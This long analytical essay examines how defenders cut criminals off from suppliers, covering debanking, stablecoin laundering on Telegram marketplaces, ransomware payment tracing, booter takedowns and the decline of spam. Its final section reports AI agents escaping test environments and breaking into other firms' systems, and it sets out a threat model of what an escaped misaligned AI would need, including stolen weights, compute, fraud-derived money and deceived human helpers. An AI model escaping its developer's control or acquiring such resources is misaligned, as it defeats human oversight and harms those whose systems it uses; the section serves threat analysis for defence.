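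Banks deny dropping customers illegally, according to American Banker's *FTC warns payment giants against political debanking*. But the OCC concluded that politics had influenced some of the largest banks' decisions about whom to serve, as PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (2026) reported in October.

The reason for a closure can be hard to prove. In 2021 Capital One closed about 385 accounts connected with the Trump Organization. The Trump Organization is suing and argues that the bank wanted to distance itself from Donald Trump after the attack on the Capitol. Capital One says it closed the accounts because of concerns about money laundering (Cushing, 2026). The Trump Organization alleges that the bank invented this explanation afterwards.

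Payment companies can also face legal action for serving a customer. The FTC's letter to Visa lists cases that the agency brought against payment companies for helping fraudulent merchants. In July 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Visa must face claims that it knowingly profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub (McGrady 2026, *Court*). The ruling did not find Visa liable. The judge dismissed the claims against the hedge funds that had lent money to Pornhub's parent company, according to Law360's *Visa Can't Escape Claims It Helped Monetize Child Porn*.

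A payment company therefore risks a lawsuit if it keeps a customer who turns out to be a criminal, and an investigation if it drops an honest one. Complaints about counterfeits are among the easier cases, because selling counterfeits is illegal in most countries and the investigator can show the goods. Notifying sellers and letting them appeal quickly would protect honest merchants from mistakes, but it would also give dishonest ones time to withdraw money and prepare another account. The bank could, however, keep holding the disputed funds until it decides the case.

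## Cryptocurrency, stablecoins and bank transfers as payment channels for fraud

Closing merchant accounts hurts sellers who take cards, but much of today's fraud involves no card payment. Ransomware gangs demand cryptocurrency. Other criminals persuade victims to send a bank transfer or to buy cryptocurrency and hand it over. These payments involve no acquiring bank that a card network could fine and no holdback that the criminal could lose.

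Online scams involve far more money than pill spam did. RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, a 2026 commentary by Tom Robinson of the blockchain-tracing company Elliptic, puts worldwide losses to online scams at $442 billion in 2025. Criminal groups hold an estimated 300,000 trafficked workers in compounds and force them to carry out these scams.

### From the victim's bank to spendable cash

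Suppose an online acquaintance persuades someone to put $20,000 into a fake investment site. The victim transfers the money from a bank to an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and buys USDT, a stablecoin issued by the company Tether. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token tied to a national currency, in this case the US dollar. The victim sends the tokens to an address shown on the site. The scammer forwards them to a money launderer, who keeps a share and returns the rest as cash, a bank deposit or cryptocurrency with no obvious link to the crime.

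In another version, the victim sends a bank transfer straight to a money mule's account, and the launderer turns it into USDT afterwards. Between them, the two routes offer five places to stop the money:

| Where | What can happen there | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sending bank | The bank questions, delays or refuses the transfer | The customer wants to pay, and the scammer may have coached them to lie |
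| Receiving account | The bank freezes the balance | The mule may move the money on within minutes |
| Exchange | The exchange checks customers' identities and freezes deposits | Some exchanges tolerate criminals |
| Stablecoin issuer | The issuer freezes tokens at a particular address | Someone must identify the address before the tokens move |
| Laundering marketplace | Police or the marketplace's own suppliers shut it down | Its merchants can join another one |

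Visa can set rules for every bank that handles Visa payments. No single company has that authority across bank transfers, cryptocurrency and stablecoins, so a defender usually needs several businesses to cooperate, often in different countries.

### Tracing ransoms to BTC-e

Early ransomware gangs took prepaid vouchers such as MoneyPak and Paysafecard. These were available only in some countries, and their issuers might have to reverse a payment or trace its recipient. Bitcoin works anywhere and has no issuer who can freeze or reverse a payment, but every transaction is public. Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues used these records in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018) to follow ransoms from the victims to the places where the gangs cashed out.

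The researchers started with Bitcoin addresses from ransom notes, 25 from real victims and another 60 from running two kinds of ransomware, Cerber and Locky, on their own machines. Both programs created a new address for each victim, so the researchers could learn nothing about other victims from an unpaid address. They therefore paid 0.001 bitcoin into each of the 60 and waited for the gangs to collect it.

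When a single transaction spends money from several addresses, the same person normally controls them all, so the researchers could link one address to the next. All 28 of their payments to Locky led to the same group of 7,093 addresses, and any one payment would have been enough to find it.

Next, they picked out the incoming payments that looked like ransoms, such as multiples of half a bitcoin for Locky. For five ransomware families, they traced $16.3 million in 19,750 likely ransom payments over 22 months. The true total was probably higher, because they could not find every address the gangs used.

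Huang and colleagues traced where the money went using records from Chainalysis, a company that labels Bitcoin addresses with their likely owners. About $3.2 million, or 41% of the money that left Locky's addresses, went to BTC-e, a Russian-operated exchange. BTC-e was also the largest identified exchange for another family, CryptoDefense. Cerber sent 6.8% of its outgoing money to BitMixer, a "mixer" that pooled customers' bitcoins to hide where they came from.

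BTC-e looked like a chokepoint. In 2017, police arrested its operator and US authorities shut the exchange down. The study's data ended soon afterwards, so they can't show whether the gangs lost money or just moved to another exchange. The 41% figure covers only Locky, and Chainalysis could not identify every destination.

An exchange that wanted to stop Locky's deposits would have had to act quickly, because bitcoins typically stayed in Locky's addresses for 1.6 days, compared with 5.3 days in Cerber's.

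Stopping the money earlier, when the victim pays, raises an ethical problem. The researchers found a way to divert Cerber's victims from its payment site but decided against using it, because victims who could not pay could not recover their files. A delay could also have raised the ransom, which Cerber doubled after five days.

Exchanges that sell bitcoins to victims face the same problem. *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) examined 13,497 ransom payments and found that they tended to start one or two transfers away from reputable exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken. These exchanges could refuse to send money to known ransom addresses, but the immediate harm would fall on the victims. Freezing the money where the gang cashes out avoids this, because by then the victim has already paid.

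### Exchanges and launderers in 2026

Ransomware gangs also use specialist launderers. NewsBTC's *Crypto Laundering Network Linked To Ransomware Gangs Dismantled By Law Enforcement* (2026) describes one called AudiA6, which processed about 10,333 bitcoins from 2021 until police dismantled it in June. Some of those bitcoins may not have come from ransoms.

Large exchanges still matter. On November 6, 2026, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) ordered American financial institutions to stop transferring money to or from MEXC Global, an exchange incorporated in the Seychelles. According to *FinCEN Ordered U.S. Financial Institutions to Cut Off MEXC Global* (2026), the Treasury linked at least $16 billion of MEXC's transactions between May 2021 and May 2026 to cybercrime and to Iranian, North Korean and Russian sanctions evasion. MEXC had also kept dealing with Garantex,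 a sanctioned Russian exchange, and its successor, Grinex.

$16 billion over five years is about $9 million a day. MEXC was processing more than $1 billion a day in September 2026, so the transactions the Treasury identified were probably less than 1% of its business. This compares different periods, and the Treasury may have missed a lot, but most of the customers a cutoff would hurt have no known link to these crimes. Because it has so much other business, MEXC has far more to lose than a criminal launderer does, and might drop its illicit customers to keep the rest.

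The order has not yet been tested. FinCEN postponed its effective date from December 10 to January 9, 2027, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Delays MEXC Global Funds Ban to January 9, 2027* (2026).

### Huione and the marketplaces that replaced it

Scammers who need a launderer can find one on a "guarantee" marketplace, a network of Chinese-language chat groups on the messaging app Telegram. Thousands of merchants there accept the stablecoin USDT as payment for money laundering, stolen personal data and fake investment sites. Each merchant leaves a deposit with the marketplace, which can use it to compensate customers who don't get what they paid for.

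Huione Guarantee, the largest, opened in 2021 and handled at least $31 billion in transactions, by Robinson's count. Silk Road, the best-known drug market on the dark web, handled $216 million. These totals can count the same dollar more than once as it passes between merchants. Huione Guarantee belonged to Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that also ran a payment company, Huione Pay.

#### The US finding and the Telegram ban

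On May 1, 2025, FinCEN found that Huione Group was "of primary money laundering concern". US officials believed it had laundered about $4 billion in illicit proceeds, according to *FinCEN Designates Cambodia-Based Huione Group a 'Primary Money Laundering Concern'* (2025). In October, FinCEN (2025) issued a final rule that bars US banks from keeping correspondent accounts for Huione. Foreign banks use such accounts to move dollars through the US banking system. US banks must also take steps to stop Huione from using another foreign bank's account.

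Telegram acted much sooner. On May 13 it banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels and usernames, and the marketplace announced that it was closing.

Huione had prepared for this by buying 30% of a rival marketplace, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, and it now recommended Tudou to its merchants. It had also launched its own stablecoin, USDH, which it claimed no one could freeze (Lawfare). The Tudou stake served much the same purpose as the spare merchant accounts that some online pharmacies kept.

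The merchants moved to Tudou almost at once. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports Elliptic's measurements from late June, about six weeks after the ban. USDT payments to Huione Guarantee had fallen to near zero, but Tudou's user count had more than doubled and its incoming payments matched Huione's old volume. Huione Group still kept some of the business. TRM Labs' *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* found that Huione Pay's transaction volume rose by 50% after the ban, probably because Tudou's merchants used it to receive payments.

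Telegram had banned another marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, in May. Xinbi opened new channels, and Telegram did not ban them. The company said it had stopped banning guarantee marketplaces because they gave Chinese users a way around their country's limits on moving money abroad. Tudou and Xinbi were soon handling close to $2 billion a month between them, and the total trade was larger than before the ban, according to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*.

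#### From Huione Pay to H-Pay

Huione Pay changed its name instead of closing. Cambodia's central bank had revoked Huione Pay's license by March 2025, and in June the bank listed a company called H-Pay as a licensed payment service. By November, H-Pay signs had replaced Huione Pay signs at the company's headquarters and several branches. A journalist who contacted a Huione hotline was told to use H-Pay's app. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in December, a notice on H-Pay's door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan".

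In June 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed extending its rule to H-Pay and any later successor. Cambodia had reportedly revoked H-Pay's license in April, after about ten months of licensed business. FinCEN expected another replacement to appear. To estimate the paperwork for banks, it assumed a 50% chance each year of having to name a new successor, because it had no data for a better estimate.

#### What closed and what remained

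Tudou eventually stopped trading on Telegram in January 2026, after handling $14.6 billion. Robinson attributes the closure to pressure from Chinese law enforcement after the collapse of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate accused of running scam compounds. In April, Cambodia sent Huione Group's chairman, Li Xiong, to China. *Аферы на 7 миллиардов долларов и торговля людьми* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the authorities seized Huione's servers in June.

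Xinbi was now the largest marketplace. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's daily incoming payments nearly doubled between May and December 2025 (Muncaster, 2026, *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*). In 2026 Robinson put its volume at $35 million a day, or roughly $1 billion a month. This is about half of what Xinbi and Tudou had handled together, so Tudou's closure may have reduced the trade for a while. But Robinson also counted dozens of similar marketplaces, and some of Tudou's merchants probably moved to those.

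Tajin Group, a fraud and laundering business, is only one merchant, but its move between marketplaces suggests that switching is quick and easy. According to Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026), it sold its services on Dabai Guarantee until April 2026 and was on Xinbi by about May. The marketplaces allow a merchant to use only one of them at a time, and Tajin closed its old shop before opening the new one. It had also traded at least 100 Telegram usernames, which made its accounts harder to follow (IntelFusions' *Fraud vendor buys 100 Telegram names to stay untraceable* (2026)).

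### Freezing stablecoins

The marketplaces are easy to replace, but nearly all of them depend on Telegram and Tether. Tether can block any address from sending USDT, wherever its owner lives. The software that runs USDT checks a list of blocked addresses before it moves any tokens, so Tether does not need the owner's password. Tether can also cancel the tokens at a blocked address and issue the same number to the police.

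The United States used both suppliers against Xinbi in September 2026. A court authorized the seizure of its Telegram channels, and the Treasury imposed sanctions, six months after Britain did. Reddick (2026), in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*, reports that the authorities also seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets connected to Xinbi, with Tether's help. Xinbi's main channel, which had hosted more than 4,600 vendors, went offline.

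At $35 million a day, $52.8 million is about a day and a half of Xinbi's trade. The damage may have been greater than that suggests, because $12 million of the money came from two wallets that Xinbi used to collect payments from vendors. Xinbi also holds deposits, so it depends on depositors believing their money is safe.

Xinbi told its users that it would switch to USDD, a stablecoin that is harder to seize. The Treasury sanctioned SafeW, whose encrypted messaging app Xinbi's merchants allegedly used, and the developer of a payment app called XinbiPay. Both companies could have helped Xinbi depend less on outside suppliers. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it "very challenging" under sanctions.

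Switching to USDD may have drawbacks for scammers and launderers, who use USDT because so many exchanges and traders accept it. A token that no one can freeze is less useful if fewer people will exchange it for cash, and its users may eventually have to convert it back to USDT, which Tether could freeze. Tether and Telegram therefore come closer to being chokepoints than any single marketplace. But both are private companies, and much depends on their willingness to act, as Telegram's change of policy in 2025 shows.

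Other freezes have recovered more money. In June 2025 US prosecutors asked a court to forfeit 225.4 million USDT (about $225.4 million). According to the US Attorney for the District of Columbia's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2025), investigators had traced it to thefts from more than 430 suspected victims. A Secret Service unit that specializes in such cases had seized nearly $400 million in digital assets over the previous decade (Fortune, 2025). Victims may get some of their money back, but the June 2025 seizure equaled only about 0.05% of that year's estimated scam losses.

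### Prince Group's bitcoins

The largest seizure shows even more clearly that taking criminals' money does not necessarily reduce crime. In October 2025 US prosecutors charged Prince Group's chairman, Chen Zhi, with conspiring to commit fraud and launder money. They also asked a court to order the forfeiture of 127,271 bitcoins, then worth about $15 billion, which the government already held. The Treasury sanctioned the group at the same time, calling it a criminal enterprise that ran online investment scams against people in the United States and elsewhere (Money Laundering News (2025)).

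The amount was almost 40 times what the Secret Service unit had seized in a decade. However, the money was savings, and the group may have lost it long before the forfeiture case. Blockchain analysts matched the coins to about 127,000 bitcoins that disappeared in December 2020 from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining business linked to Prince Group. If the analysts are right, Prince Group had operated for almost five years without this money, and the case took nothing it was using to run its scams.

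Other events disrupted the group's operations. Sanctions cut it off from banks and business partners, and in January 2026 Cambodia arrested Chen and sent him to China. Tudou stopped trading the same month. Because these events happened so close together, it is hard to say how much each contributed, but there is little sign that losing the bitcoins closed any compounds.

### Making banks share the loss

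Freezes and seizures come after the victim has paid. The sending bank can stop the money before it leaves, but checking transfers costs money and annoys honest customers. A bank that loses nothing when a customer is deceived has little financial reason to check them. The receiving bank has even less, since the victim is another bank's customer.

Since October 7, 2024, Britain has required banks and other payment companies to reimburse people whom a scammer has tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer. The reimbursement is normally due within five business days. The sending bank repays the victim and claims half from the receiving bank. It can deduct up to £100 from the repayment, and it can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent or took part in the fraud. Vulnerable customers are exempt from the deduction and the negligence test.

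If a scam costs someone £10,000 and their bank deducts £100, they get back £9,900, and the sending and receiving banks each pay £4,950. A receiving bank that lets criminals open 100 mule accounts that each receive one such payment would owe £495,000. Under the earlier voluntary arrangements, sending banks bore most of the cost, although the receiving bank is the one that can check who opens an account and notice when money passes straight through it.

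Banks and payment companies argued that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless, encourage false claims and endanger small firms. The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, had planned a limit of £415,000 per claim but cut it to £85,000 shortly before the start date. It said the lower limit would still cover more than 99% of claims. Banks also complained that social media and telephone companies, on whose services many scams begin, would pay nothing.

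The rule has benefited victims. The regulator found that in the first nine months they got back about £112 million, or 88% of the money lost in cases the rule covered. In 2023 the largest banking groups returned 67% of losses, though that figure covered a somewhat different set of cases.

The rule's effect on fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded 20% fewer cases of this kind of scam in 2024 than in 2023, but the rule applied for less than three months of 2024. In the first half of 2025, cases were 8% lower than a year earlier, while losses were 12% higher, at about £257 million. Banks may have become better at stopping small scams, such as fake online sales, while large investment scams continued. No comparable group of British banks was outside the rule, so these totals do not show how much of the change the rule caused.

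The rule does not cover a victim who transfers pounds to their own account at a cryptocurrency exchange and then sends USDT to a scammer. Neither bank has to reimburse them, because the bank transfer went to an account the victim controlled. The sending bank may still ask questions, and many British banks limit payments to exchanges. But because the new liability does not apply, banks have less reason to stop these transfers than to stop payments to mules.

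## How long the damage lasts

Spam took about four months to recover from the loss of McColo and two days from the loss of Real Host. Complaints to the card networks shut down much of the counterfeit software trade, but pharmacies kept finding new banks. Such differences depend partly on how long an attacker needs to replace what it lost, whether defenders go on to close the replacement, whether rivals can serve the attacker's customers in the meantime, and whether those customers come back.

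### A simple model of downtime

Suppose defenders need D days to find and close a resource once the attacker starts using it, and the attacker then needs R days to replace it. If this keeps happening, each cycle lasts R + D days and the attacker is down for R of them:

**share of time down = R ÷ (R + D)**

The inputs in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| Resource | Time to replace (R) | Time to find and close (D) | Share of time down |
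|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant account | 14 days | 30 days | 32% |
| Merchant account | 14 days | 7 days | 67% |
| Domain | 15 minutes | 1 day | About 1% |

Defenders gain a lot by closing a seller's merchant accounts faster. But they would have to close each new domain in about half an hour to keep the seller offline a third of the time.

The formula no longer works if the attacker has a backup ready. Suppose a seller has two merchant accounts, uses one at a time, and applies for another whenever it loses one. If defenders need 30 days to close the account in use, the replacement arrives in time, after 14 days, and downtime falls from 32% to zero. If defenders need only 7 days, the second account closes a week before the replacement arrives, so the seller is down for one week in every three, compared with two in every three without a backup. Defenders can defeat the backup by closing both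 accounts at once, if they can find both.

Repeated pressure may also make R longer. Before PayPal acted against booters (DDoS-for-hire sites) in 2014, their PayPal accounts lasted 7.8 days on average and PayPal was unavailable 20% of the time, which implies that replacing an account took about two days. With the same replacement time, cutting the accounts' average life to 3.1 days should have raised downtime to 39%. Downtime rose to 63%, so either replacement had become slower or some operators had stopped trying.

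This model describes a single attacker. The total number of attacks also depends on the attacker's rivals and customers, so measuring the effect on victims requires data on the whole market.

### Booter takedowns from 2016 to 2018

The best data of this kind covers booters. In a "reflected" attack, a booter sends small requests to other people's machines and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the machines send much larger replies to the victim. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of records from decoy machines that booters mistook for usable ones, along with the running totals of attacks that many booters displayed on their own websites.

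The researchers modeled the weekly number of reflected attacks from June 2016 to April 2019 using negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary widely. The model predicts the number of attacks from long-term growth and the time of year, including the date of Easter, because attacks rise in school holidays. It then adds a term for each period when attacks fell well below the prediction:

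**log(expected attacks) = baseline + growth + season + intervention**

For the FBI's seizures in December 2018, the intervention term was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks ran at roughly two-thirds of the level the model would otherwise have predicted. Five events matched significant falls:

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
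| A British court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize Webstresser, the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A US court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues found the falls first and then looked for events that matched them. This makes chance matches more likely, because police and courts acted against booters often enough that a random fall could easily happen near one of their actions. The researchers were therefore cautious about inferring cause, and they did not think court cases had a consistent effect.

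Differences between countries provide better evidence. After the Webstresser seizure, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but rose 146% in the Netherlands, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who led the operation.

An advertising campaign in Britain came closest to a controlled experiment. Only people in Britain saw the adverts, so the United States could serve as a comparison, which is rarely possible with a worldwide takedown. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google adverts warning young people who searched for booters that DDoS attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began to rise again a few months after the campaign.

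How long the damage lasted also depended on whether rivals could take on the closed booters' customers. Webstresser was the largest booter, but the market recovered from its loss within weeks. When one booter closed, others usually carried out more attacks, although a rush of new customers could overwhelm a small site. The December 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters at once, which left less spare capacity. The third eventually held about 60% of the market, and the market began growing again in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name.

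From then on, the totals on the booters' own websites kept growing while reflected attacks stayed roughly level. Collier and colleagues think booters were switching to botnets that send traffic straight to the victim, and the decoys could not detect these attacks. The fall in reflected attacks may therefore overstate how long the effect of the seizures lasted.

Some operators had prepared for a seizure. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a booter that had already registered a spare domain when the FBI seized its old one. Three days after the seizure, the new domain was among the world's million most popular websites.

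### Two larger waves in 2022 and 2023

On December 14, 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. On May 5, 2023, they seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had already hit in December. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies the results. Some of the researchers had helped the police by monitoring and ranking the booters, and the team ran the web page that visitors saw on the seized domains.

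After the first wave, 23 of the 48 booters never returned, and the other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours. After the second wave, all 11 returned, after a median of 42 hours. Some operators had spare domains, while others bought a new one and were online again within hours.

A booter that ran for the 142 days between the two waves and then went offline for 42 hours would be down only about 1% of the time. But the reopened sites drew 80–90% fewer visits than the old domains had. Part of this loss came from booters that never returned. The rest probably came from customers who could not find the new address, did not want to register again, or were afraid to.

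The NCA tried to add to that fear by setting up fake booters that let people create an account and then warned them that they were breaking the law. The fake sites drew only about 7,000 visits in two months, but Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* explains that they gave customers a reason to suspect that any new booter belonged to the police. On HackForums, Vu and colleagues found more talk of arrest than five years earlier and fewer claims that booters were legal.

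Losing visitors did not reduce the number of attacks for long. The researchers compared two networks of decoys, alerts from the network security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own totals. The decoys record attacks that use UDP, a type of internet traffic in which a sender can easily forge its address. NETSCOUT also records attacks that use TCP, the type of traffic that carries most web pages. The last column of this table converts the coefficients from the regressions into percentages:

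| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall after adjusting for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 43% |
| NETSCOUT, UDP | 100,000 | 70,000 | 16% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP | 300,000 | 240,000 | 1% (not significant) |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20–40% and say it lasted about six weeks at most. The second wave had no significant effect in any of the sources.

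Even the first result is uncertain, because some attack counts also fell around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. Hopscotch recorded 37% fewer attacks, almost as large a fall as in 2022, and NETSCOUT recorded 18% fewer UDP attacks, a slightly larger fall than in 2022. The AmpPot decoys and the booters' own totals showed no significant fall in 2021, which is a reason to think the takedown caused some of the 2022 fall. The researchers treat their estimate as an upper limit.

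Rivals again had plenty of capacity. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the self-reported attacks, survived both waves but did not grow much faster than before. Most of the recovery came from small new booters.

Repeating the intervention did not make it more effective here. Vu and colleagues suggest that the first wave had driven out the less committed operators, leaving those determined to continue. The booters also had almost five months to recover between waves, whereas the software manufacturer that complained to the card networks went after each new merchant account as it appeared.

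Police continued the campaign, seizing 27 more booters in December 2024. According to reports collected by Aviatrix, a network security company, another 53 domains were seized and 75,000 users were emailed in April 2026.

### SpamIt closes

The fall in spam after 2010 lasted much longer than any of these effects. Cisco (2011) recorded a 67% drop, from more than 379 billion messages a day in August 2010 to about 124 billion in November 2011. Other companies published very different totals. SiliconANGLE (2011) reports one estimate of 113 billion a day for the second quarter of 2011, while Symantec counted only 39.2 billion a day in June. But Symantec's figure was also about two-thirds lower than a year earlier, according to IT Business Edge's *June 2011 Spam and Phishing Report* (2011).

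One possible cause was the end of the pharmacy program SpamIt. In late September 2010, SpamIt's operators announced that they would stop accepting traffic on October 1. Krebs on Security (2010) reports that they blamed "numerous negative events" and growing attention, promised to pay their affiliates in full, and told them to move to other programs. An anti-spam blog suggested that these events included losing Mastercard processing in December 2009.

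Police attention may also have contributed. In late October, Moscow police told reporters about a case against Igor Gusev, the program's alleged owner. His lawyer denied that Gusev owned SpamIt, according to a press report quoted by CircleID (2010).

Spam fell as soon as SpamIt closed. Cisco measured a 20% drop, according to eWeek's *Largest Canadian Pharmacy Spammer Spamit Shuts Down*. The security company Cyren found that the daily average was about 18% lower in October than in September. M86 Security Labs saw a drop of about 40% in the first days of October and traced it to the Rustock botnet. McAfee saw a 27% drop and traced it to a different botnet, Pushdo. M86's Bradley Anstis told Krebs on Security (2010) that SpamIt's affiliates had probably been renting Rustock and had not yet joined another program.

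Spam fell sharply a second time at Christmas, when Rustock and two other botnets, Lethic and Xarvester, stopped sending it. Symantec's worldwide count dropped 58%, from 80.2 billion messages a day to 33.5 billion. SecurityWeek's *Global Spam Declines to Lowest Level Since March 2009* reports that Symantec considered SpamIt's closure only partly responsible. No one had seized Rustock's servers. Its operators were using the infected machines to fake clicks on advertisements, and by January 10 they were sending pharmacy spam again (Krebs on Security (2011)).

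### Competing explanations for the fall in spam

Microsoft's filtering service for businesses blocked 89.2 billion messages in July 2010 and only 21.9 billion in May 2011, according to PCR's *Microsoft reveals massive decrease following botnet take-down* (2011). Microsoft credited the drop to botnet takedowns, citing the action against Cutwail in August 2010 and its own seizure of Rustock's servers in March 2011.

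The Rustock seizure came too late to explain most of the decline. By the end of 2010, M86's index of spam had already fallen to a third of its June level, according to Security Today's *Even With Drop In Spam, Cybercriminals Gaining Ground* (2011). The seizure caused another drop and kept Rustock from returning to its old volume. The Cutwail action came early enough to contribute to the decline, but Kaspersky's *Collaboration is key in 2010 as global spam levels subside* (2011) estimates that the 20 control servers involved accounted for only about 10% of the world's spam.

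SpamIt's closure fits the timing of the October drop better. Other evidence also suggests that the botnets had lost customers rather than machines. Symantec found that botnets' share of spam fell to 77% by the end of 2010, from a yearly average of 88%, while the number of active infected machines rose 6% in the second half of the year (Tech Monitor). But spam had begun to fall before SpamIt announced its closure. Google's *Q3'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) shows a 16% decline from the second quarter to the third.

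Payment pressure may have contributed to SpamIt's decision to close, if losing Mastercard was one of the "negative events". The organized complaints to card networks probably caused little of the decline in Cisco's count, which had already fallen by two-thirds by November 2011. Nearly all the known complaints date from that month or later.

Arrests are harder to assess because they often came with other actions. In October 2010, Dutch police dismantled much of the Bredolab botnet, and authorities arrested its alleged creator. The FBI arrested the alleged operator of Mega-D that December, as Krebs on Security reports. Some spammers may have quit because they feared being next, but no one can tell their reasons from spam counts.

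Cisco also saw a move to targeted attacks, in which criminals send a few carefully written messages to particular employees. It estimated that criminals' annual income from mass email fell from $1.1 billion to $500 million between June 2010 and June 2011. Symantec found that targeted attacks had quadrupled since January 2011 but were still only one in 8,300 emails, according to Scientific American's *Spam Hits Lowest Point Since 2008*. The move to targeted attacks could be a result of the other events as well as a cause of the decline. Cisco said that some criminals had begun to change methods before 2011 and that the disruption of their business then forced many more to do so.

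The type of spam that disappeared does not settle the question either. Pharmacy spam fell from 64.2% of Symantec's total at the end of 2010 to 40% in June 2011. Applied to Symantec's daily counts for December (before the Christmas drop) and June, those shares imply that pharmacy spam fell by about 70% and all other spam by about 18%. Pharmacy programs closing or losing their banks would produce this pattern, but so would the seizure of Rustock, which mostly sent pharmacy spam.

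The causes also affected one another. Police attention and payment trouble may have helped to close SpamIt, and its closure left Rustock with less work. Rustock's business had not fully recovered when Microsoft seized its servers. All this happened within months, and there was no group of spammers free of these pressures to serve as a comparison. The available counts show that spam fell, but not how much each event contributed.

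The decline lasted about five years. By one of Cisco's measures, spam ran at 5,000 messages a second in 2010, then generally stayed below 1,500 until a surge in 2016 (TechCentral.ie's *Spam is making a major comeback*). Cisco's researchers attributed the surge mainly to the Necurs botnet, which helped bring spam almost back to its mid-2010 level (SecurityWeek's *Necurs Botnet Fuels Jump in Spam Email*). Around Christmas 2016, spam fell again, by more than half. The security company Sophos thought Necurs had probably gone quiet but could not prove it.

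## What a misaligned AI would need from outside suppliers

Spammers, booter operators and money launderers all rely on suppliers for things they cannot provide themselves, such as hosting or a way to take payments. A misaligned AI might rely on suppliers too. How much would depend on whose computers it runs on and what it is trying to achieve.

### Inside or outside the developer's data centers

Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* distinguishes internal from external rogue deployments. In an internal one, an AI runs on its developer's own machines without the developer's permission. In an external one, a copy of the AI runs on hardware the developer doesn't control, which requires the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) to leave the data center. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) still treated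 both as hypothetical, although AI agents had by then broken out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

An AI inside its developer's data center already has chips, electricity and a network connection, and the developer pays for them. It needs no income, bank or hosting company, so cutting off payments and hosting, which hurts spammers, would barely affect it. The developer can shut the machines down, but first it has to know what they are running. Some researchers worry that a hidden deployment could disable the systems meant to find it, while the developer's staff kept supplying it with more chips and better models.

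METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), an agent could get roughly as much compute as the employee it worked for. David Rein, who spent three weeks at Anthropic playing the part of a misaligned AI, thought the company would catch a real one within days or, at most, weeks. The companies could redact what they told METR, and any of them could have left the project without the public finding out.

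One incident in 2026 fell between the two situations. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI could have stopped them by turning off its own machines, because their weights stayed there and they did not try to find replacement compute. But they also used other people's resources. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* reports that they transferred and stored data through accounts at four or more other services, and could run code in an environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company.

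### What an external copy would need

Outside the data center, an AI would have to find its own replacement for everything the developer had been providing:

| Need | Does it recur? | Could the AI get it without paying? | Does it grow with the AI's ambitions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, once the AI has a copy | Yes, by theft, or by using a model that anyone can download | Somewhat, because harder tasks may need a better model |
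| Compute | Yes, for as long as the AI runs | Yes, but the owner may notice and cut it off | Yes, with the number of copies and the work they do |
| Money | Only if the AI pays for things | Yes, through theft, fraud or gifts | Yes, if it buys what it needs |
| Online accounts | Yes, when providers close them | Often, because many are free | Somewhat |
| Human help | Now and then | Sometimes, by deceiving or persuading people | Yes, especially for physical work |

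Compute is the only item on this list that every external copy needs all the time, and a large model needs a lot of it just to start. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, would take up 5 terabytes. A common type of AI server has eight Nvidia H100 chips with 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so the model would need at least eight of these servers. Storm and Srizbi ran on ordinary home computers, which could not run such a model. Smaller models need much less hardware, but they are usually less capable.

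Some agents are small programs without their own model weights. They send each question to a model at an AI company and act on the answer. Such an agent can run almost anywhere, but it stops working if the AI company closes its account and it cannot find another model.

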